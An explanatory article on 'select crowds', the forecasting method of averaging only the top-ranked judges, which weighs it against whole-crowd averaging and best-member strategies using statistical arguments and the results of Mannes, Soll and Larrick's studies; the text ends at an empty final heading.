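# Select crowds: does discarding the worst judges improve the wisdom of crowds?

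## What is a select crowd?

A select crowd is the few judges in a larger group whose past answers have been the most accurate. The method scores each judge's earlier answers against the truth, ranks the judges by accuracy, and averages the next answers of the top *k* with equal weight, ignoring the rest. A judge is any source of estimates, such as an economist forecasting inflation, a visitor to a fair guessing the weight of an ox, or a computer model giving the chance of rain.

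The name dates from *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), a journal article by the decision researchers Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. The rule gives each of the top *k* judges in a group of *N* a weight of 1/*k* and each of the others a weight of zero. It had already appeared in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an earlier manuscript by the same researchers, which put *k* typically at three to six. Two older strategies are special cases of the rule. With *k* = 1 it becomes the best-member strategy, which relies on the top-ranked judge alone; decision theorists also call this "follow the leader", the label used in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017). With *k* = *N* it becomes the whole-crowd average, the benchmark that a select crowd has to beat. When the answers are categories, such as diagnoses, the selected judges vote.

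Mannes and colleagues give an example from the *Wall Street Journal*. In January 2006 the newspaper printed six-month forecasts from about fifty economists and named one of them, Sung Won Sohn, as the most accurate over the previous half-year. A finance chief planning investments could follow Sohn or average the panel's forecasts. Sohn's next forecasts ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. One judge's record can mislead badly, which is one reason to rely on several good judges instead.

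### Why averaging works

*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) describes a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the closest guesses won prizes. The median of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the actual dressed weight was 1,198 pounds.

Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found a median of 1,208 pounds and a true weight of 1,197. The mean of all the guesses was also 1,197, even though about half of the entrants missed by 35 pounds or more.

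Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority of Galton's entrants were butchers, farmers and other cattle men, who judged the meat weight of animals as part of their trade. Galton had mentioned butchers and farmers too, but alongside people who followed their own fancies. Entrants wrote a name, an address and an estimate on their cards, but not an occupation, so the proportion of experts remained a matter of opinion. If Perry-Coste was right, the most famous crowd in the literature was already missing many of the worst judges before anyone averaged its estimates.

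The errors cancelled because some guesses were too high and others too low. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, called this bracketing, which happens when two judges' answers fall on opposite sides of the truth. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give an example in which the true value is 100 and two judges say 110 and 120. They miss by 10 and 20, or 15 on average, and their mean of 115 also misses by 15, so averaging gains nothing. If the second judge says 80 instead, the individual misses are still 10 and 20, but the mean is 95 and misses by only 5.

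Bracketing can be less common than the ox example suggests. Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, and two students' estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date in only 17.6 percent of cases. Averaging the two still cut a student's error by about 7 percent.

### What averaging guarantees

The average of a set of answers is never further from the truth than its members are on average. For squared error the relation is exact. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem, and Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, writes it as crowd error = average error − diversity. Spelled out:

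(average answer − truth)² = mean of (each answer − truth)² − mean of (each answer − average answer)²

The last term, diversity, measures how far apart the answers are, and it cannot be negative. In the bracketing example, answers of 110 and 80 have a mean squared error of 250 and a diversity of 225, so the squared error of their average is 25, or 5 squared. Answers of 110 and 120 have the same mean squared error but a diversity of only 25, so the squared error of their average is 225, or 15 squared.

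The guarantee extends to other ways of measuring error, provided that the penalty is convex, meaning that it grows at least in proportion to the miss. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a post on the blog M-Phi, presents the result as a mathematical fact rather than a pattern that might have failed to hold. In *Interpreting Point Predictions* (2016), the economist Charles Manski likewise uses algebra to explain why the mean of survey forecasts regularly beats the individual forecasts. Showing that a crowd beat its typical member is therefore no evidence that the crowd was well chosen, since a badly chosen crowd would have done so too.

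Many people mistake the upper limit on a crowd's average error for the error they should expect. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast attendance at film screenings and typically missed by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would typically be, 67 answered 30. That is the upper limit, reached only if all five always miss in the same direction. If their errors were independent, unbiased and bell-shaped, the average would typically miss by about 15.

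The whole committee's average has half the typical member's error, but it is still less accurate than the best forecaster, who misses by 10. The algebra doesn't compare the average with the best judges. Under the same assumptions, the average of only the two best misses by about 11. When judges differ this much and we know for certain which are best, averaging the whole committee is the worst of the three choices.

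Real crowds also do worse than many of their members on any one question. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 topics to nearly 2,000 people online and took the median or the most popular answer as the crowd's. On average, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third were better. Over all twenty questions on a topic, the crowd rose to about the 85th percentile, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly while the crowd was steady. Almost every question has some people who beat the crowd, but they are often different people each time, and a select crowd helps only if enough of the same people do well repeatedly.

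### Skill, shared errors and hindsight

A judge's track record is a sample of their true accuracy, which is the accuracy they would show over very many questions, with luck mixed in. How closely a ranking by track record matches one by true accuracy depends on the spread of skill, or how much judges differ in true accuracy (the literature calls this "dispersion in expertise"). If all five committee members had the same long-run error of 30, one of them would still top the table after ten films, and the ranking would sort them by luck. Mannes and colleagues point out that very easy and very hard tasks both shrink the differences between judges that a ranking depends on.

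Error correlation is the degree to which judges are wrong in the same direction on the same questions. The judges who said 110 and 120 erred in the same direction, so averaging their estimates could not remove the error. The same happens when economists all miss the same recession. Low error correlation makes bracketing likely, so a less skilled judge whose errors differ from the others' can improve an average more than a skilled judge who repeats what the others think.

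Ranking judges also requires a score. For quantities, the usual choice is the absolute or squared error. For forecasts of events, it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Some studies, such as *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018), add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. The 0.04 then becomes 0.08 and the scale runs from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different studies cannot always be compared directly.

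Page's identity applies to the Brier score because the score is a squared error. Suppose two forecasters say 90 and 60 percent and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.16, a mean of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75 percent scores 0.0625. The two forecasts could not have bracketed the outcome, since no probability exceeds 1. Averaging still improves the score because squaring penalizes a large and a small error more than two moderate ones.

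The last term, hindsight selection, means choosing the judges, or the number of judges, using results that nobody would have had in advance. In almost any crowd some subset did better than the whole, and anyone can find it afterwards. One entrant at Plymouth guessed the ox's weight to the pound, but nobody knew that until the ox was weighed, and it is weak evidence of how well the entrant would judge another ox. A fair test ranks the judges on earlier questions only and scores the selected group on later ones. It also fixes *k* beforehand, because trying every group size on the same data and reporting the best one also makes the rule look better than it is.

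### Dropping people, trimming answers and drawing small groups at random

Three procedures reduce the number of answers to average, and writers on crowds easily confuse them. To see how they differ, suppose the film committee's members, listed from best record to worst, forecast 190, 235, 175, 225 and 215 visitors for the next screening. The whole-crowd average is 208.

A select crowd of three drops *people*. It keeps the forecasters with the best records, whatever they say this time, and gets 200.

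A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers, whoever gave them. Here it removes 235 and 175 and averages the rest to get 210. Those two forecasts came from the members with the second and third best records, while both of the weakest forecasters stayed in. Trimming guards against wild answers and needs no track record, so it can be used in a one-off contest like Galton's. It does not always help. Wallis notes that trimming Galton's guesses equally at both ends moves the estimate from the mean, which was exactly right, towards the median, which was 11 pounds too high.

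Drawing three members at random uses neither their records nor their answers, so it shows the effect of group size alone. The ten possible trios range from about 193 to 225, and their mean is again 208. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, drew thousands of random groups from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average squared error fell steeply up to about five forecasters and hardly changed after ten. It levelled off at about 80 percent of a single forecaster's error for economic growth and about 60 percent for inflation, because the economists' errors were correlated and averaging could not remove the part they shared.

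If five or ten randomly chosen economists do nearly as well as forty, that is a reason to run a cheaper survey, but not to discard the worst judges, because a random group never beats the full crowd on average. Soll describes the difference, using the same survey, in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* Larger groups were always better when economists were picked at random. But when economists were ranked by their performance over the previous five quarters, the ten best were more accurate than the whole panel, and adding lower-ranked ones made the average worse.

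### The advice that select crowds challenged

Before select crowds, the standard advice was to combine many forecasts and keep the weights simple. *Combining forecasts*, a review of the evidence, recommends using five or more methods where feasible, starting from equal weights, and trimming extreme forecasts. Across 30 comparisons, equal weighting reduced error by about 12.5 percent relative to the typical individual forecast. More elaborate weights often failed to improve on the plain mean, a result that economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The main question was whether to rely on one expert or combine everyone's judgments, and combining them was usually more accurate.

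Around 2014, several teams studying economists, forecasters of current events and fantasy football players reported that a smaller, smarter crowd could beat the full one. *A bunch of papers about the widsom of smaller, smarter crowds*, a Decision Science News blog post, listed six papers that had appeared at about the same time, one of them on trimming. The results challenged the old advice because the new rule kept its most successful part, equal weighting. A select crowd counts its remaining judges equally, so it needs only a ranking good enough to separate better judges from worse ones, not finely estimated weights. The first few judges supply most of the benefit of averaging, so dropping the others loses little error-cancelling, at least where the ranking is sound.

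Choosing a select crowd requires a track record for ranking the judges, which averaging everyone does not. The teams also disagreed on what makes a judge poor. Mannes and colleagues ranked people by their own past errors, whereas Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, scored each judge by their contribution to the group.

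## When does removing a judge make an average more accurate?

Removing a judge takes one set of errors out of the average but leaves fewer errors to cancel one another. One inequality determines which effect is larger, based on how inaccurate the judge is, how accurate the others' average is, and how often the judge errs on the same side as the others.

### The condition

Average the answers of *k* judges and call the error of that average *E*. Let *M* be the mean of *E*² over many questions. A further judge makes an error *e*, with a mean squared error of *v*. Let *C* be the mean of *e* × *E*, which is positive when the judge and the group tend to miss in the same direction. If the judge joins with equal weight, the error of the new average is (*kE* + *e*)/(*k* + 1), and its mean square is

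(*k*²*M* + 2*kC* + *v*) / (*k* + 1)²

The larger group is more accurate if this is smaller than *M*. Multiplying both sides by (*k* + 1)² and subtracting *k*²*M* gives

*v* + 2*kC* < (2*k* + 1)*M*

If the left side is larger, the group's average is more accurate without the judge. The inequality applies to biased judges, correlated judges and any distribution of errors, as long as accuracy is measured by squared error.

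Suppose the judges are unbiased, meaning each judge's errors average to zero over the long run, and their errors are independent. Then *C* is zero, and *M* is the others' average squared error divided by *k*. A judge is worth dropping only if *v* exceeds (2 + 1/*k*) times that average squared error. This threshold is three times the average with one other judge, 2.25 times with four others, and close to twice in a large crowd.

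A judge's typical error is the square root of their mean squared error, which for an unbiased judge is the standard deviation of their errors. Taking square roots of these limits therefore expresses them as typical errors. In a large crowd of independent judges, removing a judge helps only if their typical error is more than about 41 percent larger than the others'. In a group of five, it must be more than 50 percent larger.

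### Five judges, three kinds of error

Suppose that five unbiased judges have typical errors of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and that we know which judge has which error. The worst judge's typical error is 80 percent larger than the best judge's. The table gives the typical error of the average when we keep the best one, two, three, four or all five judges, under three assumptions about how their errors are related.

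| Judges kept | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | Same shared error of 8 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Best two | 7.8 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Best three | 7.0 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Best four | 6.6 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| All five | 6.4 | 10.9 | 9.6 |

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging all five is more accurate than dropping the fifth. The other four have an average squared error of 174, so dropping the fifth judge would help only if that judge's squared error exceeded 2.25 times 174, or about 392. That corresponds to a typical error of almost 20. The fifth judge's squared error is 324, which corresponds to a typical error of 18.

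With a correlation of 0.5, the best choice is to drop three judges and keep the best two. For the third judge, who would join those two, *M* is 91, *v* is 196 and *C* is 77, so the left side of the inequality is 196 + 4 × 77 = 504 and the right side is 5 × 91 = 455. Adding the third judge therefore makes the average worse, although it improved the average when the errors were independent. The weakest of the five judges makes the average worse once the correlation passes about 0.09, the fourth at 0.18, the third at 0.35 and the second at 0.65. Near each of those points, dropping the judge hardly changes the result.

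The last column shows that correlation alone does not determine whether removing a judge helps. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, weaker judges carry more of the common error, as if they all overreacted to the same news and the worst overreacted most. Often, though, the common error comes from a surprise that affects everyone equally, such as an oil shock that no economist foresaw. An equal shared error adds the same amount to *v*, *C* and *M*, and so adds (2*k* + 1) times that amount to both sides of the inequality, where it cancels. Whether to remove a judge then depends only on the judges' separate errors. In the last column, every judge has a shared error of 8 plus an independent error that brings the total to 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18, and any group of two or more does about equally well.

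The same cancellation applies to a bias that all the judges share, because choosing among them cannot remove it. Klein and Sprenger (2013), in *Modeling Individual Expertise in Group Judgments*, proved a parallel result for averages that give better judges more weight. If the whole group has the same bias, the size of that bias does not affect the weighted average's advantage over the plain average.

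When forecasters' errors are highly correlated, a judge who is only slightly worse than the others can make the average less accurate. Diebold and colleagues estimated an average correlation between economists' forecast errors of about 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation at the shortest horizon they studied. Suppose the correlation were the same for every pair, and nine equally good economists were deciding whether to add a tenth to their average. If their errors were independent, the tenth could be 45 percent worse than the others and still help. That margin falls to about 3.5 percent at a correlation of 0.6 and 1.4 percent at 0.8. But the harm from including a slightly worse economist is also small. At 0.8, a tenth economist who is 10 percent worse raises the average's squared error by less than 2 percent. These margins are only a guide, because Diebold and colleagues also found that statistical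 tests reject equal correlation in this survey.

### When the best judge should stand alone

In the film committee described by Mannes and colleagues, whose members typically miss by 10 to 50, the best forecaster alone is more accurate than the plain average of any larger group if the errors are independent. Under the inequality, adding a second judge to a single judge helps only if the second's squared error is less than three times the first's. If the typical misses are treated as standard deviations, the best forecaster's squared error is 100 and the second forecaster's is 400, which is four times as large. The second forecaster's typical error would have to be below 17.3 to help. Each later forecaster also fails the test.

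Plain averages do badly here because they give the person who misses by 50 the same weight as the person who misses by 10. But this committee is an extreme case because its worst member errs five times as much as its best. The calculation also assumes that we know how the members rank in skill.

### When the ranking itself may be wrong

Track records give only an estimate of how judges rank in accuracy. If two judges have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 10 and 12, ranking them by total squared error on the same five past questions puts the better judge first only about 65 percent of the time. With twenty questions the figure is 79 percent, and with fifty it is about 90 percent.

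This reduces the expected gain from following the leader. The two judges' mean squared errors are 100 and 144. Choosing one by coin toss gives an expected squared error of 122, and always choosing the better judge gives 100, so ranking them can reduce the error by at most 22. Choosing the judge with the better record on five questions gives about 115, which is some 30 percent of the possible reduction. A fifty-question record gives about 104, or 80 percent. (In general, the share is twice the chance of a correct ranking, minus one.) Averaging the two judges gives a much lower error, 61, and needs no ranking.

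Judges are easier to rank when the gap in their skill is larger. After five questions, a judge with an error of 10 ranks ahead of one with an error of 18 about 89 percent of the time. A wider spread of skill therefore helps a select crowd in two ways, by making the right choice both more valuable and easier to find. Correlation also makes ranking easier, because errors common to both judges partly drop out of the comparison. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of ranking the first pair correctly rises slightly, to 67 percent after five questions and 93 percent after fifty.

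To see how good a ranking must be before dropping judges improves accuracy, we can return to the five judges with a correlation of 0.5, whose full group errs by 10.9. If the ranking were worthless, the chosen group would be a random one. Diebold and colleagues proved that, averaged over all possible groups of a given size, the mean squared error of a group's average depends only on the judges' average squared error and the average product of two judges' errors. This makes it easy to calculate how much accuracy is lost by relying on a worthless ranking.

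| Judges kept | Typical error if the ranking is perfect | Typical error if the ranking is worthless | Share of the possible gain needed to beat all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.0 | 14.3 | 82% |
| Two | 9.5 | 12.3 | 54% |
| Three | 9.8 | 11.5 | 39% |
| Four | 10.3 | 11.1 | 31% |

The last column shows how far a ranking must move the squared error from its value under a worthless ranking towards its value under a perfect one for removing judges to help. Relying on the top judge alone requires an excellent ranking, while a mediocre one is enough for dropping only the weakest judge, though the possible improvement is smaller. With a perfect ranking, keeping two judges gives the lowest error, but keeping three is nearly as accurate and still helps when the ranking contains many more mistakes.

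In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman simulated five judges with between 32 and 256 past answers each. They compared the plain average with several alternatives, including one that kept only the top three judges, and built a statistical test of whether the past answers justify switching from the plain average to an alternative. For the four alternatives that differed most clearly from equal weights, including the top three, the test detected a truly better alternative 53 percent of the time with 32 past answers per judge and 99 percent of the time with 128. When the plain average was in fact better, the test wrongly rejected it less than 10 percent of the time at every sample size. Few panels have 128 scored answers per member, so a cautious manager would often stay with the plain average even when a better alternative existed.

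In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked how sure someone must be about an individual before preferring that person's answer to the crowd's. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its answers has a lower expected squared error than the answer of one member drawn by a lottery, which may favour more skilled members. Their formula allows for bias, correlation and any distribution of errors. The longer journal version concludes that an individual can be expected to beat the plain average only if the lottery picks a highly skilled judge almost every time.

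The film committee's average has a mean squared error of 220. Suppose someone picks the best forecaster with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. Their expected squared error is 100*q* + 1,350(1 − *q*), which is below 220 only if *q* exceeds 90 percent. If the mistaken picks are always the second-best forecaster, *q* only has to exceed 60 percent. Even a five-question record would usually be enough in this committee, because the forecaster with an error of 10 would be ahead of the one with an error of 20 about 92 percent of the time. But if the errors ranged from 10 to 18 and were uncorrelated, the average would be more accurate than the best judge, even if someone knew for certain who the best judge was.

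Davis-Stober and colleagues compare the crowd with a single person, so their result is strong evidence against the best-member strategy but weaker evidence against a select crowd. In the example of five judges with a correlation of 0.5, the average of two or three judges is more accurate than both the best judge and the average of all five.

### Accuracy, agreement and group size

Psychologists had worked on the trade-off between accuracy and agreement long before anyone named select crowds. Hogarth (1978) measured a judge's skill by validity, the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. In the form that Broomell and Budescu (2009) give in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Hogarth's formula for the average of *J* experts is

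validity of the average = √*J* × mean validity / √(1 + (*J* − 1) × mean correlation between experts)

The correlation here is between the experts' answers, not their errors. If every expert has a validity of 0.5 and every pair correlates at 0.5, the average of three experts has a validity of 0.61, the average of ten has 0.67, and the average of an unlimited number would have only 0.71. Ashton and Ashton (1985) read this work as suggesting that a small number of forecasts captures much of the benefit.

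The formula also shows why a record of individual skill is an incomplete guide to whom to keep. The average of the three experts above has a validity of 0.61. A fourth expert with a validity of 0.6 would be individually stronger than any of them, but would leave the average at 0.61 if their answers correlated at 0.8 with each of the others'. An expert with a validity of only 0.4 and a correlation of 0.1 would raise it to 0.69. Mannes and colleagues, drawing on Hogarth, likewise conclude that a less expert panel of independent judges can beat a more expert panel whose members make similar errors.

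Agreement is partly a sign of skill, however, because good judges track the same truth. Two experts who each have a validity of 0.9 must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Validity also ignores constant bias, so someone who is always exactly 20 too high has perfect validity but a large squared error.

Broomell and Budescu's second formula treats *J* experts whose errors correlate at ρ as equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent experts. Ten economists whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more economists with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1.25. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to committees whose members share biases.

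Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, worked out how the best mix of forecasters changes with group size. Their model divides forecasters into types. Members of a type are equally accurate, and their errors have more in common with one another than with those of other types. The most accurate type should hold the majority in a small group, but in a large group the type whose members' errors have the least in common should dominate, even if it is less accurate.

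As a group grows, the best mix can shift toward less accurate forecasters who share less error. In an invented example, type A forecasters have a mean squared error of 100, and the mean product of two members' errors is 60. For type B, the figures are 200 and 30. The mean product of an A's error and a B's error is zero. The best group of three has two As and one B, the best group of five has two As and three Bs, and in a very large group two-thirds should be Bs. Adding members averages out the Bs' individual errors but not the error that As share. Choosing by track record would take every A before any B, and the resulting loss in accuracy grows with the group. Two As have a mean squared error of 80, against 75 for one of each type. Three As have 73, against 58 for the best group of three, and a very large group of As has 60, against 20 for the best mix.

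*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015), by Davis-Stober and the same three co-authors, extends the analysis to biased members and finds that in large groups diversity trades off against accuracy at a constant rate. Davis-Stober and colleagues had already argued that the ideal is disagreement in opposite directions rather than independence. A judge whose errors tend to run opposite to the others' has a negative *C* in the inequality above, which can make up for a large *v*. Natural crowds rarely contain many such judges. In *Combining Forecasts: On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (2025), Elliott and Liao found positively correlated errors in every pair of economists they examined.

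Elliott and Liao also asked when plain averaging performs worst compared with the best possible weights. They assumed equally accurate forecasters, correlations of zero or more and no negative weights. In the worst case, the best weights are equal for some forecasts and zero for the rest. The discarded forecasts are as accurate as the others, but they are near-copies of one another, so a plain average counts nearly the same opinion many times.

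How much it helps to remove redundant forecasts depends on how many there are. Elliott and Liao simulated a procedure that tries every group of three or more forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest error over 100 past periods. With six forecasts, where averaging only two was ideal, the plain average had a squared error of 1.69, compared with 1.53 for the procedure and 1.50 for the ideal. With eight forecasts, only one of them redundant, the plain average scored 1.16 and the procedure 1.21, because searching for the right group added more error than the redundant forecast did. When Elliott and Liao drew the pattern of correlations at random instead, the plain average usually performed within 5 percent of the best weights, and estimating weights from past data can easily add more error than that.

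### Why a weak or biased judge can be worth keeping

A select crowd gives each judge either a full share or nothing, but many judges who do harm with a full share would help with a smaller one. For independent, unbiased judges, the best weight is proportional to one divided by the judge's mean squared error, so it is never zero. In the film committee, the forecaster who misses by 50 would get a weight of just under 3 percent, and the committee would err by 8.3, compared with 10 for its best member alone. Klein and Sprenger proved that any set of weights between equal shares and the best weights beats the plain average, even if it ranks some judges in the wrong order. Their theorem doesn't cover select crowds, because a weight of zero lies outside that range.

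Votes work in a similar way. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider a group with two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority is right about 88 percent of the time, less often than either strong member alone. If the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the weak members decides when they don't, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time.

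A biased judge can even deserve the same weight as the others. Suppose four judges each have a bias of +6, meaning that they guess 6 too high on average, plus independent random errors with a typical size of 10. Their average has a typical error of 7.8. A fifth judge has the same random error but guesses 15 too low on average. This judge's typical error is 18, against about 11.7 for each of the others, so they rank last in accuracy. Including them still cuts the group's typical error to 4.8, because their bias offsets the others'. If the fifth judge guessed 15 too high on average instead, they would be just as accurate individually, but including them would raise the group's typical error to 9.0.

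Averaging can still improve accuracy when judges are biased. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment by Simmons, Nelson, Galak and Frederick (2011), who had changed the betting information to bias people's predictions. The crowd was not very accurate, but its average still beat its individual members in every condition. This result does not show whether keeping the most biased bettors was better than dropping them.

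Correcting a judge's steady bias is simpler than removing the judge. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who has measured a judge's mean error can subtract it from the judge's next answer. If all five judges in the example were corrected this way, their average would err by 4.5. The correction uses the same past answers as a ranking and keeps the fifth judge in the group.

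## How did select crowds do in the study that named them?

Data are needed to tell how often real track records are good enough for dropping judges to help. Mannes and colleagues tested the rule on real answers twice. Their 2012 manuscript compared strategies on 40 laboratory data sets and on forecasts of six economic indicators. *The wisdom of select crowds*, the article that named select crowds, added simulations and analysed 90 data sets.

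### The published recommendation

Soll outlined the larger study in a talk at the Wharton School in April 2013. Mannes and colleagues used the 90 data sets, which came from economic forecasting and psychology experiments, to compare the whole-crowd average, a single top expert and the average of five top-ranked judges. They called the five-judge strategy robust, meaning that it performs well in a wide range of conditions, and said the other two were not. They advised ranking experts by recent performance and averaging the top five. The 2014 article also used five judges and called the strategy robust.

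The rule is a compromise between relying on one expert, which suits some crowds, and averaging everyone, which suits others. People seldom know which kind of crowd they have, so a strategy that comes a close second in both could be the safest choice. In the 2012 manuscript, the team asked for simulations to test this by varying the spread of skill, the independence of the judges and how well past performance predicts future performance.

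According to Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, the study that named select crowds combined economists' forecasts of seven indicators, including consumer prices, interest rates and unemployment, from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Crowds of about 5 to 13 economists were the most accurate. Five is therefore a rule of thumb from the small end of a broad range, and a crowd of ten would have done about as well.

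The detailed figures below all come from the 2012 manuscript, not the published article. The manuscript's test was smaller than the article's and used largely different data. Only one of its six indicators, nominal GDP, is among the seven that Olsson and Loveday list.

### How the 2012 test worked

The laboratory data came from six earlier studies, in which nearly 1,400 people made about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. Everyone answered privately, and 18 of the 40 data sets came from experiments in which people were paid for accuracy. The economic data consisted of about 28,000 forecasts, made six months ahead, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1969 and 2009. They covered nominal GDP, its price index, corporate profits, consumer spending, housing investment and inventories. A typical survey had 28 to 35 forecasts of each indicator.

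Mannes and colleagues ranked the judges by either a recent record, which covered only the last question or survey, or a cumulative record, which covered all earlier ones. In the laboratory data, the cumulative record weighted all past questions equally. For the economists, it gave the newest error a weight of 30 percent and older errors progressively less, so the last five surveys made up about 83 percent of a long-serving economist's score. The typical economist on the panel made only 10 to 14 forecasts of any one indicator.

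The researchers ranked judges using only earlier answers, so hindsight did not affect which judges they chose. In the first round, when nobody had a record, they picked judges at random. They tested select crowds of every size from two to ten.

To compare questions about temperatures with questions about prices, the researchers divided each strategy's absolute error by the average absolute error of the individual judges on the same question. A score of 1 means the strategy did as well as the average judge, and lower scores are better. For example, if the judges miss a temperature by 12 degrees on average and the whole-crowd average misses by 8, the whole-crowd average scores 8/12, or 0.67.

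### A clear win over experts, a small one over the crowd

| Strategy | Laboratory, recent record | Laboratory, cumulative record | Economists, recent record | Economists, cumulative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-crowd average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Select crowd, mean of sizes 2 to 10 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Best member | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Select crowds had between 13 and 25 percent less error than the best-member strategy, and the difference was statistically clear in all four comparisons. The whole-crowd average also beat the best member. It was more accurate than the judge with the best recent record in 35 of 40 laboratory data sets, and the judge with the best cumulative record in 27. Among economists, it beat the recent leader on five of six indicators and the cumulative leader on all six.

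The comparison with the whole-crowd average was much closer. In the laboratory, select crowds had about 8 percent less error with cumulative records but about 5 percent more with recent ones. Among economists, select crowds had 6 percent less error with recent records and 4 percent less with cumulative ones. Only the 6 percent gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it came from one panel's forecasts of six indicators.

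The results also varied with crowd size. In the laboratory, a select crowd chosen on recent records needed five members to match the whole-crowd average, and no size beat it. With cumulative records, two members were enough to match it and seven beat it, scoring 0.56. Among economists, three members beat the full panel with recent records and six did with cumulative records, both scoring 0.75. Picking the best of the nine sizes afterwards relies on hindsight. The table's row of averages avoids this by including the bad sizes as well as the good ones.

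In 2013, Soll advised averaging the top five judges on recent performance. This would have gained nothing in the 2012 laboratory data, where five judges chosen that way scored 0.66, against 0.63 for everyone. But "recent" meant only one question there, while Soll's later example from the economists' survey used the previous five quarters.

In the laboratory, select crowds chosen on cumulative records were significantly more accurate than those chosen on recent records. Longer records didn't help with the economists, perhaps because the weighting made the cumulative record little more than a year long in practice. Another possible reason is that many economists left the panel before they had built up a useful record.

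Averaging the whole crowd's estimates gave an error 37 percent lower than the average judge's in the laboratory and 21 percent lower among economists. Because economists' errors are so highly correlated, cutting a panel of them from thirty members to five also loses little accuracy, and even a modest improvement in average skill can make up for the loss.

### Why people like the rule

Select crowds also appeal to people who distrust averages. In the film-committee survey, most adults expected the average of all five forecasts to miss by 30 people, the average of the individual errors. Mannes and colleagues also asked about averaging only the two best members' forecasts, and 59 of the 96 answered 15, again the average of the individual errors. Many people therefore expect a select crowd to halve the committee's error, but with independent errors the reduction would be only about a quarter.

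This mistake explains why people avoid averaging everyone, but not why they would choose two judges over one. Someone who expects an average to perform like its average member should always pick the best forecaster, who misses by 10.

In a second study, 64 students considered five ways to use the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists to predict the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Forty of them rated each method's accuracy from 1 to 7. The select crowd, which averaged the five most accurate economists from the last period, scored 5.22, the same as the single economist with the best long-run record. The whole panel's average scored 4.28, slightly below last period's best economist at 4.40. Of the 24 students who ranked the methods instead, ten put the select crowd first, nine chose the economist with the best long-run record and two chose the whole panel. In the team's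 own economic data, the judges with the best long-run records were the least accurate option in the table, so the students' confidence in that economist may have been misplaced.

### Eighty students and eleven economists

The third study paid 80 students $5 plus an accuracy bonus that averaged $3.53. Over 24 rounds, they predicted the Treasury bill rate by relying on 11 economists who had taken part in every half-yearly *Wall Street Journal* survey from January 1994 to July 2005. The students saw the economists' past errors but not their next forecasts. Half could choose either one economist or the average of all 11. The other half could also average any subset.

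When students could only pick a single economist or average the whole panel, they picked a single economist 80 percent of the time. When they could also pick a subset, they did so 59 percent of the time, averaged the whole panel 28 percent of the time and relied on one economist 13 percent of the time. Pairs were the most popular subset, accounting for 29 percent of all choices.

Having the extra option cut the students' average error from 0.52 to 0.50 percentage points. Averaging all 11 economists every time would have cut it to 0.48. Only 16 of the 80 students beat that simple policy.

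| Policy followed in every round | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average all 11 economists | 0.48 |
| Average the top two from the previous round | 0.51 |
| Average the top three from the previous round | 0.47 |
| Average the top six from the previous round | 0.46 |

Pairs were too small for this panel. Averaging the top three economists would have beaten averaging the whole panel in 16 of 23 rounds, and averaging the top two in 12. Six was the best size, but students chose six economists only 14 times in 960 decisions. Nobody could have known beforehand that six would be best, and even averaging the top six would have had only about 4 percent less error than averaging the whole panel.

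Track records drew students away from averaging the whole panel, a strategy that would have served most of them better. In the first round, before the economists had track records, 66 of the 80 students averaged the whole panel. In later rounds, the median number who did so was 17. More information did not correct this. Among students who could choose subsets, those who saw the economists' average past errors as well as their latest ones were more likely to rely on a single economist instead of a select crowd.

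### Hedging between experts

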